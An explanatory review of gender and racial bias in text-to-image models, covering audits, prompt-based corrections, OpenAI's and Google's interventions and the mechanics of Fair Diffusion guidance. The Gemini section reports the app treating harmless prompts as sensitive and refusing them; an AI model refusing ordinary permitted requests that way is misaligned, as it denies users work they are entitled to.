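FLUX.1-schnell makes much better pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its scores are almost the same. DALL·E 3 has the lowest gender score but a higher skin tone score than three of the other models, so progress on one attribute does not guarantee progress on another. RealisticVision v6.0, a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on a smaller set of photorealistic images, was the most skewed model in the full study, scoring 0.871 for gender and 0.806 for skin tone. Jin and colleagues suggest that such models pick up more bias from the smaller dataset, so an audit of a base model may not apply to the versions people download.

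*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (September 2025) tested DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade with 50 images for each of 30 professions. It found a significant departure from an equal gender split in more than 110 of the 120 combinations of model and profession, where chance would produce about six. This count cannot establish the paper's conclusion that no model was better than the others, because it ignores the size of each departure. With 50 images, a split is significant once it is about 14 points from 50%, so 65/35 counts the same as 100/0.

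*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) also found that DALL·E 3 was the least skewed of the models tested. The study used 21,140 images from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The average distance from an equal gender split was 0.195 for DALL·E 3 and 0.381 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where 0.5 would mean that every occupation showed only one gender. But the study generated only four images per prompt. If the distance was calculated separately for each prompt, a perfectly balanced model that drew one person per picture would score 0.19 by chance, so the figure for DALL·E 3 may overstate its skew. Jin and colleagues' result for DALL·E 3 is more reliable because it is based on 100 images per prompt.

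OpenAI's later models have had less thorough audits. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with a small sample from GPT-image-1. Across five occupations, men made up 68.5% of the people from GPT-image-1 and 84.5% of those from the open models. Among programmers, 80% were men for GPT-image-1 and 97–100% for the open models. But all the construction workers were men in every model's images. With 20 images per occupation, the margin of error for GPT-image-1 is about 20 points.

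Men made up 35% of the nurses generated by GPT-image-1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 40–42% of those generated by the other three models. The paper calls 35% the better result, although it is further from an equal split.

These figures also conflict with those from ContextBias. About 40% of SDXL's nurses were men in one audit and about 1% in the other. Both audits are from 2026, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. The cause could be the prompts, the generation settings or the classifiers. Without a rerun that changes one of these at a time, neither figure can be treated as SDXL's true share of male nurses. Comparisons between models are safest within a single audit.

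### What does "a person" look like?

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) used four prompts that mention no occupation: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026, and generated 400 images per prompt from each model. It labelled the 3,200 images with DeepFace, an open-source face analysis library.

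| Prompt | Women from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women from GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| An individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| A person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| Someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two products have opposite defaults, so the combined figure of 61.5% women describes neither. GPT Image 1.5 also produces almost no women for "a human being" but a large majority for "someone", though most people would treat these words as interchangeable. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have concluded that the model underrepresents women or that it overrepresents them, depending on the prompt.

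Older findings do not predict these defaults. Balestrio cites a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image defaults to women even more strongly than Stable Diffusion defaulted to men. This could be a side effect of an attempt to correct a male bias, but Google has not published enough about the model for outsiders to check.

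DeepFace labelled most people in both models' images as White, 95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, and 38 people in GPT's as Black and 6 as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people were rare in both sets.

The racial figures depend on a single classifier, DeepFace, which may have labelled some people with medium skin tones as White. The average skin tone in Gemini's images was between 4.2 and 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, depending on the prompt, compared with about 3.5 in GPT's. These measurements are also imperfect, because the women in Gemini's images often wore blush or warm make-up, which made their skin register as darker. Human labels would help to check the 96% figure, although an error large enough to make either set look diverse seems unlikely.

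### Prompts in other languages

The English prompt "an accountant" doesn't specify a gender. The usual German word, *Buchhalter*, is grammatically masculine and can mean either a male accountant or an accountant of any gender. If a model generates a man, the cause may be a stereotype or the word's masculine meaning. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) introduced MAGBIG, a set of carefully translated occupation prompts, to study such differences. Each occupation has a direct prompt that uses the job title and an indirect one that describes the work, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession".

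Klassert and colleagues extended MAGBIG and compared English with German on newer models. German prompts appear at first to reduce gender bias, because they bring the share of women closer to half. That share rose from 14% to 30% in images of construction and maintenance jobs, and fell from 72% to 59% in images of healthcare and social services jobs.

But the German prompts also included explicitly feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin*. If the shares for each field include these titles, some of the extra women in construction appear because the prompts specified women. The direct prompts allow a fairer comparison, and with them Playground v2.5 drew about 70% men in English and more than 80% in German. Averaged over occupations, the distance from an equal gender split did not differ significantly between the two languages. The apparent improvement therefore probably comes from the mix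 of prompts.

Indirect and group prompts gave more balanced results than job titles in both languages, as earlier work on MAGBIG had found. This fits the explanation that part of the stereotype comes from job titles, but describing the work instead does not remove the stereotype.

Language had a clearer effect on apparent race. The table shows the share of faces that FairFace labelled as White.

| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
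|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

With German prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced only about one face in 30 that was not labelled White. This may be because German captions in the training data mostly accompany pictures from German-speaking countries, so the model associates German with those places. A user in Berlin might want images to reflect the location to some extent, but German speakers of other backgrounds are almost absent from these results. An audit only in English would have missed this and ranked the model as the second most diverse of the five, although it was the least diverse in German.

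## Can instructions in the prompt correct the output?

The simplest correction changes the text that the image model receives and leaves the model alone. It works even on products whose weights are secret, and OpenAI has corrected its outputs without retraining since 2022. A general appeal adds a sentence in favour of fairness or diversity to the prompt. Attribute sampling has a program pick an attribute at random for each picture and write it into the prompt. Rewriting hands the prompt to a language model, which expands it under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. (Fair Diffusion does something else again, because its instructions go through a separate guidance channel.)

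The table shows what each technique might do when a user asks for two pictures with the neutral prompt "a photo of a firefighter". The rewritten prompts are invented.

| Technique | Text for the first picture | Text for the second picture |
|---|---|---|
| General appeal | a photo of a firefighter if all genders can be a firefighter | the same |
| Attribute sampling | a photo of a female firefighter | a photo of a male firefighter |
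| Rewriting | a Korean woman in her thirties checks a hose beside a fire engine | a grey-haired man in a soot-stained jacket leaves a burning house |

### Why sampling controls the mix

An image model generates each picture separately, with no record of the others in the batch, so it cannot compensate for three male firefighters by making the next one a woman. Adding a request for fairness to the prompt only changes the probability that each picture shows a woman, from one unknown value to another. Users cannot predict from the wording whether the new value will be 30% or 100%.

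With sampling, a program fixes the share before the image model starts. Let t be the fraction of prompts that ask for a woman, a the fraction of those that produce one, and b the fraction of prompts for a man that produce a woman anyway. The share of women is then

q = t·a + (1 − t)·b

If the model follows every request, a is 1, b is 0 and q equals t. Someone who wants equal shares sets t to 0.5, and someone who wants software developers to match the US workforce sets it to 0.203. With random draws at t = 0.5, one in eight batches of four will, on average, show a single gender. A program can prevent this by assigning each gender to exactly two of the four prompts.

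*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a full version of this method. A language model looks up a target distribution for the occupation and population the user names, and the system samples prompts for different groups from that distribution. If the model finds no reliable statistics, the system uses equal shares of the skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Because the system states its target, an auditor can compare the pictures with it.

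The random draw of attributes should come from an ordinary random-number generator, which can sample from a stated distribution without any prompting. Some systems leave the draw to the language model instead. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the model to draw a gender, race and height from stated distributions "using your own judgment", and another that tells it to write a random string first and use that as a seed.

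### When the model ignores the attribute

Sampling gives the intended mix only if the image model draws what the prompt specifies. It usually does for gender in simple occupation prompts. The ContextBias audit found match rates of 99.3% or higher, which would keep the sampled mix within a percentage point of its target.

Harder scenes give worse results. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one naming a stereotypical attribute and one naming its opposite. They took the stereotypes from two collections of human-written sentences for testing language models. Qwen-Image generated three pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model judged which attribute each picture showed.

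Across all scenes, Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of requests against it. The gap depended on how strong the model's default was. When none of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. When all three showed it, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests against it 54%. In that case, 31% of the pictures that should have gone against the stereotype showed it instead. The model drew a man in every picture when asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

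At those rates, if half the prompts for such a scene named one attribute and half named the other, about 27% of the pictures would show the attribute that goes against the stereotype and 64% would show the stereotypical one. To make the two equally common, about 81% of the prompts would have to name the attribute that goes against the stereotype. A developer can make this adjustment only after measuring how well the model follows requests for each kind of scene.

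The 54% comes from difficult cases. Dai and colleagues chose the scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype, and many of the attributes are races, religions or professions, which are harder to recognise in a picture than gender. Their difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference from ContextBias, since even in the gender scenes both requests succeeded together only 53% of the time. The asymmetry looks solid. It reappeared with new seeds and with a second judge, and in Stable Diffusion 3 the gap grew from zero in scenes with no default to 58.6 points in scenes with the strongest default.

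Even when sampling produces the right number of female firefighters, how they are portrayed still depends on the model. Smith and colleagues call prompt engineering a superficial patch because it leaves the model's associations in place, which affect the images again as soon as someone leaves out the added words. They also object that the method makes users responsible for fairness. That is true when users must type the attributes themselves, but not when a product samples them automatically.

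### What general appeals have achieved

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of ethical appeals in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* They wrote 246 prompts about professions, objects and weddings. Some included an appeal that named no group, so any change would have to come from the ethical advice. Others included an irrelevant moral remark as a control. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion and two small models, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini.

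The table gives their gender scores for professions, based on CLIP's labels for the pictures. A score of 0 means that every profession had equal numbers of women and men, and 1 means that each profession showed only one gender.

| Words added to the prompt | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
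| "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "if compassion is the basis of morality" | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Stable Diffusion was the only model in which both appeals did better than both irrelevant remarks. In DALL·E-mini, the remark about compassion reduced the skew more than either appeal, and in minDALL·E one of the appeals made the skew worse. Stable Diffusion's best score, 0.66, still corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17.

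The models seem to have responded to particular words more than to the meaning of the appeal. When Bansal and colleagues removed "irrespective of their gender" from the appeal, DALL·E-mini again drew police officers as mostly men and people wearing make-up as mostly women. With the phrase included, it drew men wearing make-up. Stable Diffusion, given a gender appeal, drew more women than men as police officers, so the appeal replaced one skew with another.

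Human annotators also found that with the gender appeal, the average number of good Stable Diffusion pictures per profession fell from 8.5 to 3. The model often drew several people at once, perhaps because the appeal mentions "all individuals", and the annotators couldn't assign these pictures a gender. With three good pictures per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would score 0.50 on average. Bansal and colleagues say they are not presenting appeals as an effective way to reduce bias in practice.

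Newer models respond more strongly to instructions, but no more predictably. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared neutral prompts with fairness-aware ones for occupations including chief executive, software engineer, nurse, teacher and athlete. With the fairness-aware prompts, DALL·E 3's chief executives came closer to racial parity, at 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White, but they all became female, as did its software engineers. Grok-2 often switched to showing only women as chief executives, software engineers and teachers, and it showed few or no White people in several occupations. SDXL Turbo often switched to showing only women as athletes. FLUX.1-dev changed less, and the size of the change varied by occupation.

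### Rewriting and system prompts

A language model can help because it may recognise which details a prompt leaves open, but it can also fill them in with its own stereotypes. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand neutral occupation prompts into long descriptions. The model often added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s" without being asked.

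Their main subject is a newer design in which a language model replaces CLIP as the text encoder. In Qwen-Image, for example, the language model reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt, and its internal representation guides the image generator. The system prompt changes this representation, so it can change the picture even if the language model does not write a new prompt.

Park and colleagues built a set of 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a full paragraph. They generated ten images per prompt with each of eight models, four of which use a language model as their encoder. They then measured how far the images were from equal shares by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, skipping any attribute that the prompt stated. The four models that use a language model had higher bias scores on average than the other four.

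This comparison doesn't show that the language models caused the difference, because the eight models also differ in training data and much else. The ranking also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o labelled the images, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language model of this kind, scored 0.886, above SANA1.5 at 0.859.

Changing the instructions within one model is a better test. The table shows average bias scores for 256 neutral occupation prompts. A score of 0 means the groups have equal shares, and 1 means every picture for a prompt shows the same group.

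| Instructions | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instructions | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten, default system prompt kept | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the score by less than 0.015 in both models, so the default instructions account for very little of the skew in the pictures. Removing them had a clearer effect on the text embeddings, weakening the associations with gender. The fixed fairness instructions, a general appeal placed in the system prompt, made both models slightly more biased.

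Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped either. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings rather than the people.

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, a method that writes new system instructions for every prompt. The language model first lists the stereotypes that the prompt might evoke, then writes instructions that keep whatever the user specified and encourage variety in the rest. For "a female data engineer", the instructions should keep the gender and vary the age and ethnicity. FairPro adds about 5% to Qwen-Image's generation time and 23% to SANA1.5's. The improvement shrank when Park and colleagues left out the listing of stereotypes or did not show the language model the user's prompt.

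FairPro lowered the scores more than any other single-step change Park and colleagues tried, but the mix of people in the pictures remained far from equal. Across all levels of detail, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. Park and colleagues count three gender categories, so if their score is the usual L2 distance from equal shares divided by its maximum, an even split between women and men would score 0.5. On that scale, the drop is roughly from 95 in 100 pictures showing the same gender to 87. FairPro encourages variety without specifying who appears in each picture, so it has the same weakness as an appeal for variety.

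Dai and colleagues also found that correction depends on knowing which stereotype to look for. They tested rewriting the prompt and shifting its embedding, and scored the results on both bias and faithfulness to the prompt. Scores rose by up to 9.5 points in the best set-ups when they supplied the stereotype that belonged to the scene, but by at most 2.9 when the system had to look it up in a database.

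Barve and colleagues report much larger effects from rewriting. Their index of stereotypical content fell by 69% for occupations, 61% for prompts about places and cultures, and 51% for prompts built on adjectives. But the index also counts clothes and settings, which a rewriter can change without changing the share of women.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI was early to correct a public product in this way. In July 2022 it announced, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, a technique that it applied "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI said it wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. With the technique applied, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave neither the starting rate nor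 the resulting shares, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also did not explain how the technique worked.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in the images from an early trial were mostly White, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts, to describe more diverse people. At first, the rewriting sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human features to things that weren't human.

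The card also compares several versions of the rewriter by how well their prompts matched OpenAI's guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

| ChatGPT's system prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Having a second language model check the prompt would have improved the score far more than tuning the system prompt did. The test scored prompts, so it doesn't show how the finished pictures would have changed.

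OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has the most detailed figures on images, and compares DALL·E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o. For each prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", OpenAI generated 20 images.

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

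GPT-4o did better on every measure, but for more than half of the prompts all 20 pictures showed the same gender. The last measure is easy to satisfy, since one woman among 19 men is enough. A model that drew women 5% of the time would satisfy it in about 64% of sets of 20 pictures.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 system card, which reported that the people DALL·E 3 generated were mostly female before OpenAI tuned the prompt rewriting. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may be enough to explain the difference. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would move the correction from the prompt into the model.

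OpenAI's later documents don't show whether this worked. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how often the systems blocked sexual, violent or hateful images, but neither gives demographic shares. Version 2.0 also introduced a thinking mode that elaborates on basic prompts before generating an image, so someone's gender or race could again be decided in a hidden step. In Dai and colleagues' test, neutral pictures from GPT Image 2 scored 3.49 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5, the highest of four models. Its images also matched the prompts most often, at 99.6%. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16 on stereotyping but returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, so the two models' scores cover different sets of scenes.

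### Gemini, February 2024

Google's attempt to make its Gemini app show a range of people failed publicly. Google added image generation to the app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that users soon posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that the app seemed to refuse to draw White people. Within about three weeks of the launch, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

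In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, writes that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, so someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog should get a range of people. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular culture or period, should produce exactly what the user asked for.

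Raghavan names two faults. The tuning to show a range of people did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range, which explains the Vikings. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive, which explains at least some of the refusals. Raghavan says Google did not intend the app to refuse to create pictures of any group.

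The first fault is easy to build into a system. A prompt for "a Viking" doesn't specify race, so it is literally a neutral prompt, just like "a firefighter". A rule that adds variety whenever race is missing will treat the two alike, and telling them apart requires some knowledge about Vikings. Google did not publish the details of its tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tuning was prompt rewriting and how much was in the model's weights.

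Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable", in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He promised changes to the company's structure and product guidelines, and more testing before launches.

### The cost in historical accuracy

Five months later, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same problem in other models in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people. They used 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender, each covering a group of participants in a historical event. GPT-4o labelled who had taken part, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two people checked the labels for 130 cases and judged about 93% of them correct.

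The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without an appeal to diversity. They used FairFace to label the faces, then checked whether the presence or absence of each of seven racial groups matched the record. The table shows the results for DALL·E 3. The last column converts their diversity measure into the average number of racial groups per picture beyond those in the record.

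| Prompt | Racial groups correctly present or absent | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Appeal for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Appeal "irrespective of" race or skin colour | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The appeals lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points. But its pictures already contained too many racial groups without them. Some of the surplus may come from FairFace, since one mislabelled face in a crowd is enough to add a group. OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts may also have added some diversity.

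Wan and colleagues report that the appeals increased the divergence from historical diversity by 181.66% on average. This matches the average of four increases for DALL·E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and over 300% for each of the two gender tests, which started from a very low base. The gender results also probably contain a copying error, because one row is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures. The race results are therefore more reliable evidence.

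Fact-Augmented Intervention addresses this problem by adding facts about who took part in the event to the prompt, alongside the instruction to diversify. A language model supplies these facts from its training or from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Only telling the language model to think step by step worked less well, because its output sometimes stated that everyone involved had been male and then proposed ways to diversify them anyway.

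With retrieved facts, DALL·E 3's racial accuracy was higher than it had been without an appeal. The test favours this version because the retrieved facts and the correct answers both came from Wikipedia, through the same search procedure. All 756 cases were historical, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval would make images of "a firefighter" less varied. The system might find that most firefighters are men and draw them that way, unless someone had told it when to follow the facts and when to follow a target.

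OpenAI now does its own testing for this kind of error, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". In the 2025 addendum, DALL·E 3's pictures showed the expected attributes 92% of the time and GPT-4o's 97%. These scores are much higher than those Wan and colleagues reported, but OpenAI included only cases where everyone should share the attribute tested. Events with a mix of participants are harder, because the model has to include the groups that were there and leave out those that were not.

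## How does Fair Diffusion steer image generation?

Fair Diffusion gives the attribute to the denoising network as a separate input and leaves the user's prompt unchanged, whereas attribute sampling edits the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, and the journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), tested it on more models. Because the method needs no training and doesn't change the model's weights, a user can turn it on or off for each image.

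Friedrich and colleagues wanted to give instructions separately from the prompt because inserting words into a prompt takes some understanding of language. A program has to find the right place for "female", which is difficult when the prompt only implies a person. New words also tend to change the whole composition of the image.

### From the prompt to an instruction

Fair Diffusion starts with a lookup table that lists the concepts to correct and the fairness instructions for each. When a user types "a photo of the face of a firefighter", the program finds "firefighter" in the table, along with the descriptions "female person" and "male person" and a probability for promoting each.

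The system then picks one description at random to promote and suppresses the other. With equal probabilities, it promotes "female person" and suppresses "male person" for about half of the pictures, and does the reverse for the rest. A user who wants 70% women sets the probability of promoting "female person" to 0.7. For age, Friedrich and colleagues used three descriptions ("child, young person", "middle-aged person" and "old person"), promoting one at random and suppressing the other two.

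### The extra guidance term

At each denoising step, the system adds one term to the formula for classifier-free guidance:

g = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · (ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)) + γₜ

The new term, γₜ, is the fair guidance. It comes from Semantic Guidance, a general method for editing images while a model generates them, which many of the same researchers introduced in *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023). In one example from that paper, steering a portrait of a king away from "male" and towards "female" produces a queen.

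To calculate γₜ, the network makes one more noise prediction for each description. With two descriptions it makes four predictions per step instead of two, which roughly doubles the computation. The direction for description eᵢ is

ψᵢ = ±(ε(xₜ, eᵢ) − ε(xₜ, ∅))

with a plus sign if the system is promoting the description and a minus sign if it is suppressing it.

SEGA then discards most of this direction. It keeps only the numbers furthest from zero, on the assumption that these carry the concept, and multiplies them by an edit scale s:

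μᵢ = s where |ψᵢ| reaches its λ-th percentile, and 0 elsewhere

With a threshold λ of 0.95, SEGA keeps the top 5%, or about 820 of the 16,384 numbers in a standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent. When Brack and colleagues added glasses to a face, the positions of the selected numbers closely matched the area where the glasses appeared. They found that 1–5% of the numbers was enough for most edits, while changing a whole picture's style took about 10%.

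The last ingredient is momentum, a running average νₜ of the earlier guidance:

γₜ = Σᵢ aᵢ μᵢ ψᵢ + s_m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

Here aᵢ is the weight of each description (normally 1), s_m sets how much of the average to add, and β sets how slowly the average changes. The average starts at zero. Momentum strengthens the guidance wherever its direction stays the same from step to step. If the guidance were otherwise identical at every step, an s_m of 0.3 would eventually make it about 1.4 times as strong.

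The system also waits through a warm-up period before it adds γₜ. The early steps settle most of the composition, so a longer warm-up preserves more of the original image. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, so the guidance starts close to full strength.

The table compares the firefighter example in *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), the code released with the paper, with the defaults in Hugging Face's *Semantic Guidance* documentation.

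| Setting | Firefighter example | Hugging Face default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt guidance scale (w) | 7 | 7.5 |
| Edit scale (s) | 4 | 5 |
| Threshold (λ) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Warm-up | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Momentum scale (s_m) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Momentum kept from one step to the next (β) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The library's default settings change twice as many numbers as the example's settings, and by larger amounts, so someone who uses the defaults may get different shares and larger changes to the picture.

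### One step in numbers

Consider again the invented firefighter from the explanation of classifier-free guidance. In each pair, the first number represents the helmet and the second how masculine the face is. Without the prompt, the network predicted noise of (0.20, 0.10). At w = 7.5, ordinary guidance changed the noise estimate to (−0.40, −0.05), which moved the latent from (0.50, 0.00) to (0.90, 0.05), a slightly masculine face.

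Suppose the draw now selects a woman, the warm-up is over, and momentum is switched off.

1. For "female person", the network predicts (0.21, 0.13). Subtracting the unprompted prediction gives a direction of (0.01, 0.03).
2. For "male person", it predicts (0.19, 0.08), a difference of (−0.01, −0.02). The system is suppressing this description, so it reverses the signs to get (0.01, 0.02).
3. SEGA keeps the larger number in each direction and drops the other, leaving (0, 0.03) and (0, 0.02).
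4. Multiplying both by an edit scale of 4 and adding them gives γ = (0, 0.20).
5. The full guided prediction is (−0.40, −0.05 + 0.20), or (−0.40, 0.15). Subtracting it from the latent leaves (0.90, −0.15).

The face is now on the feminine side, and the helmet is unchanged because SEGA dropped the small numbers that would have altered it. If the draw had selected a man, γ would have been (0, −0.20) and the result (0.90, 0.25).

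Kim and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion lost influence at high guidance scales, and the same numbers show why. The scale w multiplies the prompt's push towards a masculine face but leaves γ unchanged. At w = 12.5, the second number ends at −0.05 instead of −0.15. A user who raises the prompt guidance therefore has to raise the edit scale too. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did this when applying the method to newer models, keeping the two scales in the ratio 4 to 7.5.

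Chakraborty and colleagues also had to change the method for FLUX.1, which makes a single prediction per step with the guidance already built in. Because there is no unprompted prediction to subtract, they measured each direction from the prompted prediction instead. Using four descriptions per picture raised the computation to three to five times the normal amount, depending on the model.

### What if the gender settles during the warm-up?

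The warm-up protects the composition, but a person's gender can also form in the early steps. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by giving a model a prompt for one gender for between the first fifth and the first two-fifths of the steps, then a prompt for the other gender. The second gender appeared in 81% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 71% from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 50% from FLUX.1. It appeared in every picture from PixArt-Σ, where gender forms later.

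They also checked how soon the model's interim predictions showed the requested gender. It was recognisable in 90% of the predictions after about 26% of the steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 21% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11% in FLUX.1. A warm-up of 10 steps out of 50 lasts for 20% of the process, so in FLUX.1 it would end well after the face had become recognisably male or female. The guidance would then have to change a gender that was already visible.

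The experiment gives a reason to expect steering to fail more often against a strong default, such as when the draw selects a woman for an occupation the model almost always shows as male. However, the experiment swapped one prompt for another, which differs from adding fair guidance, and an image's gender may be settled later in generation when the prompt is neutral than when it names a gender.

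### Why a fair draw can give an unfair result

The draw controls which instruction the system uses, but the picture may not follow it. Let p be the probability of promoting women. Let q_f be the fraction of those pictures that show a woman, and q_m the fraction of pictures promoting men that show a man. The share of women is

p · q_f + (1 − p) · (1 − q_m)

This is the formula for attribute sampling, with steering in place of words in the prompt. With p = 0.5, q_f = 0.90 and q_m = 0.98, the share is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 46%. Although the draw is fair and both instructions usually work, this share is at the edge of the 46–54% band. With 250 pictures per audit, nearly half of audits of this occupation would measure a share outside the band.

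When p is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 0.5 + (q_f − q_m)/2, so the share depends only on the difference between the two success rates. It stays inside the band as long as they are within 8 points of each other. An even split is therefore poor evidence that steering works. If both instructions succeeded only 70% of the time, the failures would cancel out and the share would still be 50%. To find such failures, an auditor has to record the gender drawn for each picture and compare it with the gender shown.

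The failures no longer cancel out when the target is uneven. If a user asks for 70% women and both instructions succeed 90% of the time, the share of women is 66%.

As with attribute sampling, a developer who has measured the two rates can adjust the draw. In the first example, setting p to about 0.545 brings the share to 50%. Replacing the random draw with a fixed allocation would also help in large batches. If Fair Diffusion promoted women in exactly 125 of the 250 pictures, the standard error of the share would fall from 3.2 points to about 1.5, because most of the chance variation comes from the draw.

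To measure how often edits succeed, Brack and colleagues generated 250 faces from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had three people label each result. The gender edit applied to 241 faces. At least two labellers agreed on 99.2% of these, and all of those edits had succeeded. Across ten attributes, the success rate was 95%, with baldness lowest at 82.1%.

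That is close to perfect, but steering is easier for a random person because the model doesn't strongly associate that subject with either gender. Friedrich and colleagues report only the final shares for occupations, so q_f and q_m are unknown for occupations, where they matter most. Brack and colleagues also state that SEGA has no guarantees. Its mathematical justification assumes exact predictions, which real networks don't make.

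### Results for 150 occupations

Friedrich and colleagues regenerated the 37,500 Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures from their audit, adding fair guidance with a 50% chance of promoting each gender. The median share of women moved into the 46–54% band for both the mostly female and the mostly male occupations. The share also moved into that band for each of the six occupations they show separately, including firefighter, designer and aide.

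Some occupations still differed from an even split, which the medians don't show. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the remaining spread may arise because gender is not binary and can't be determined from appearance. Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the spread, because about one occupation in five would fall outside the band even if steering worked perfectly. Unequal success rates could explain more of it.

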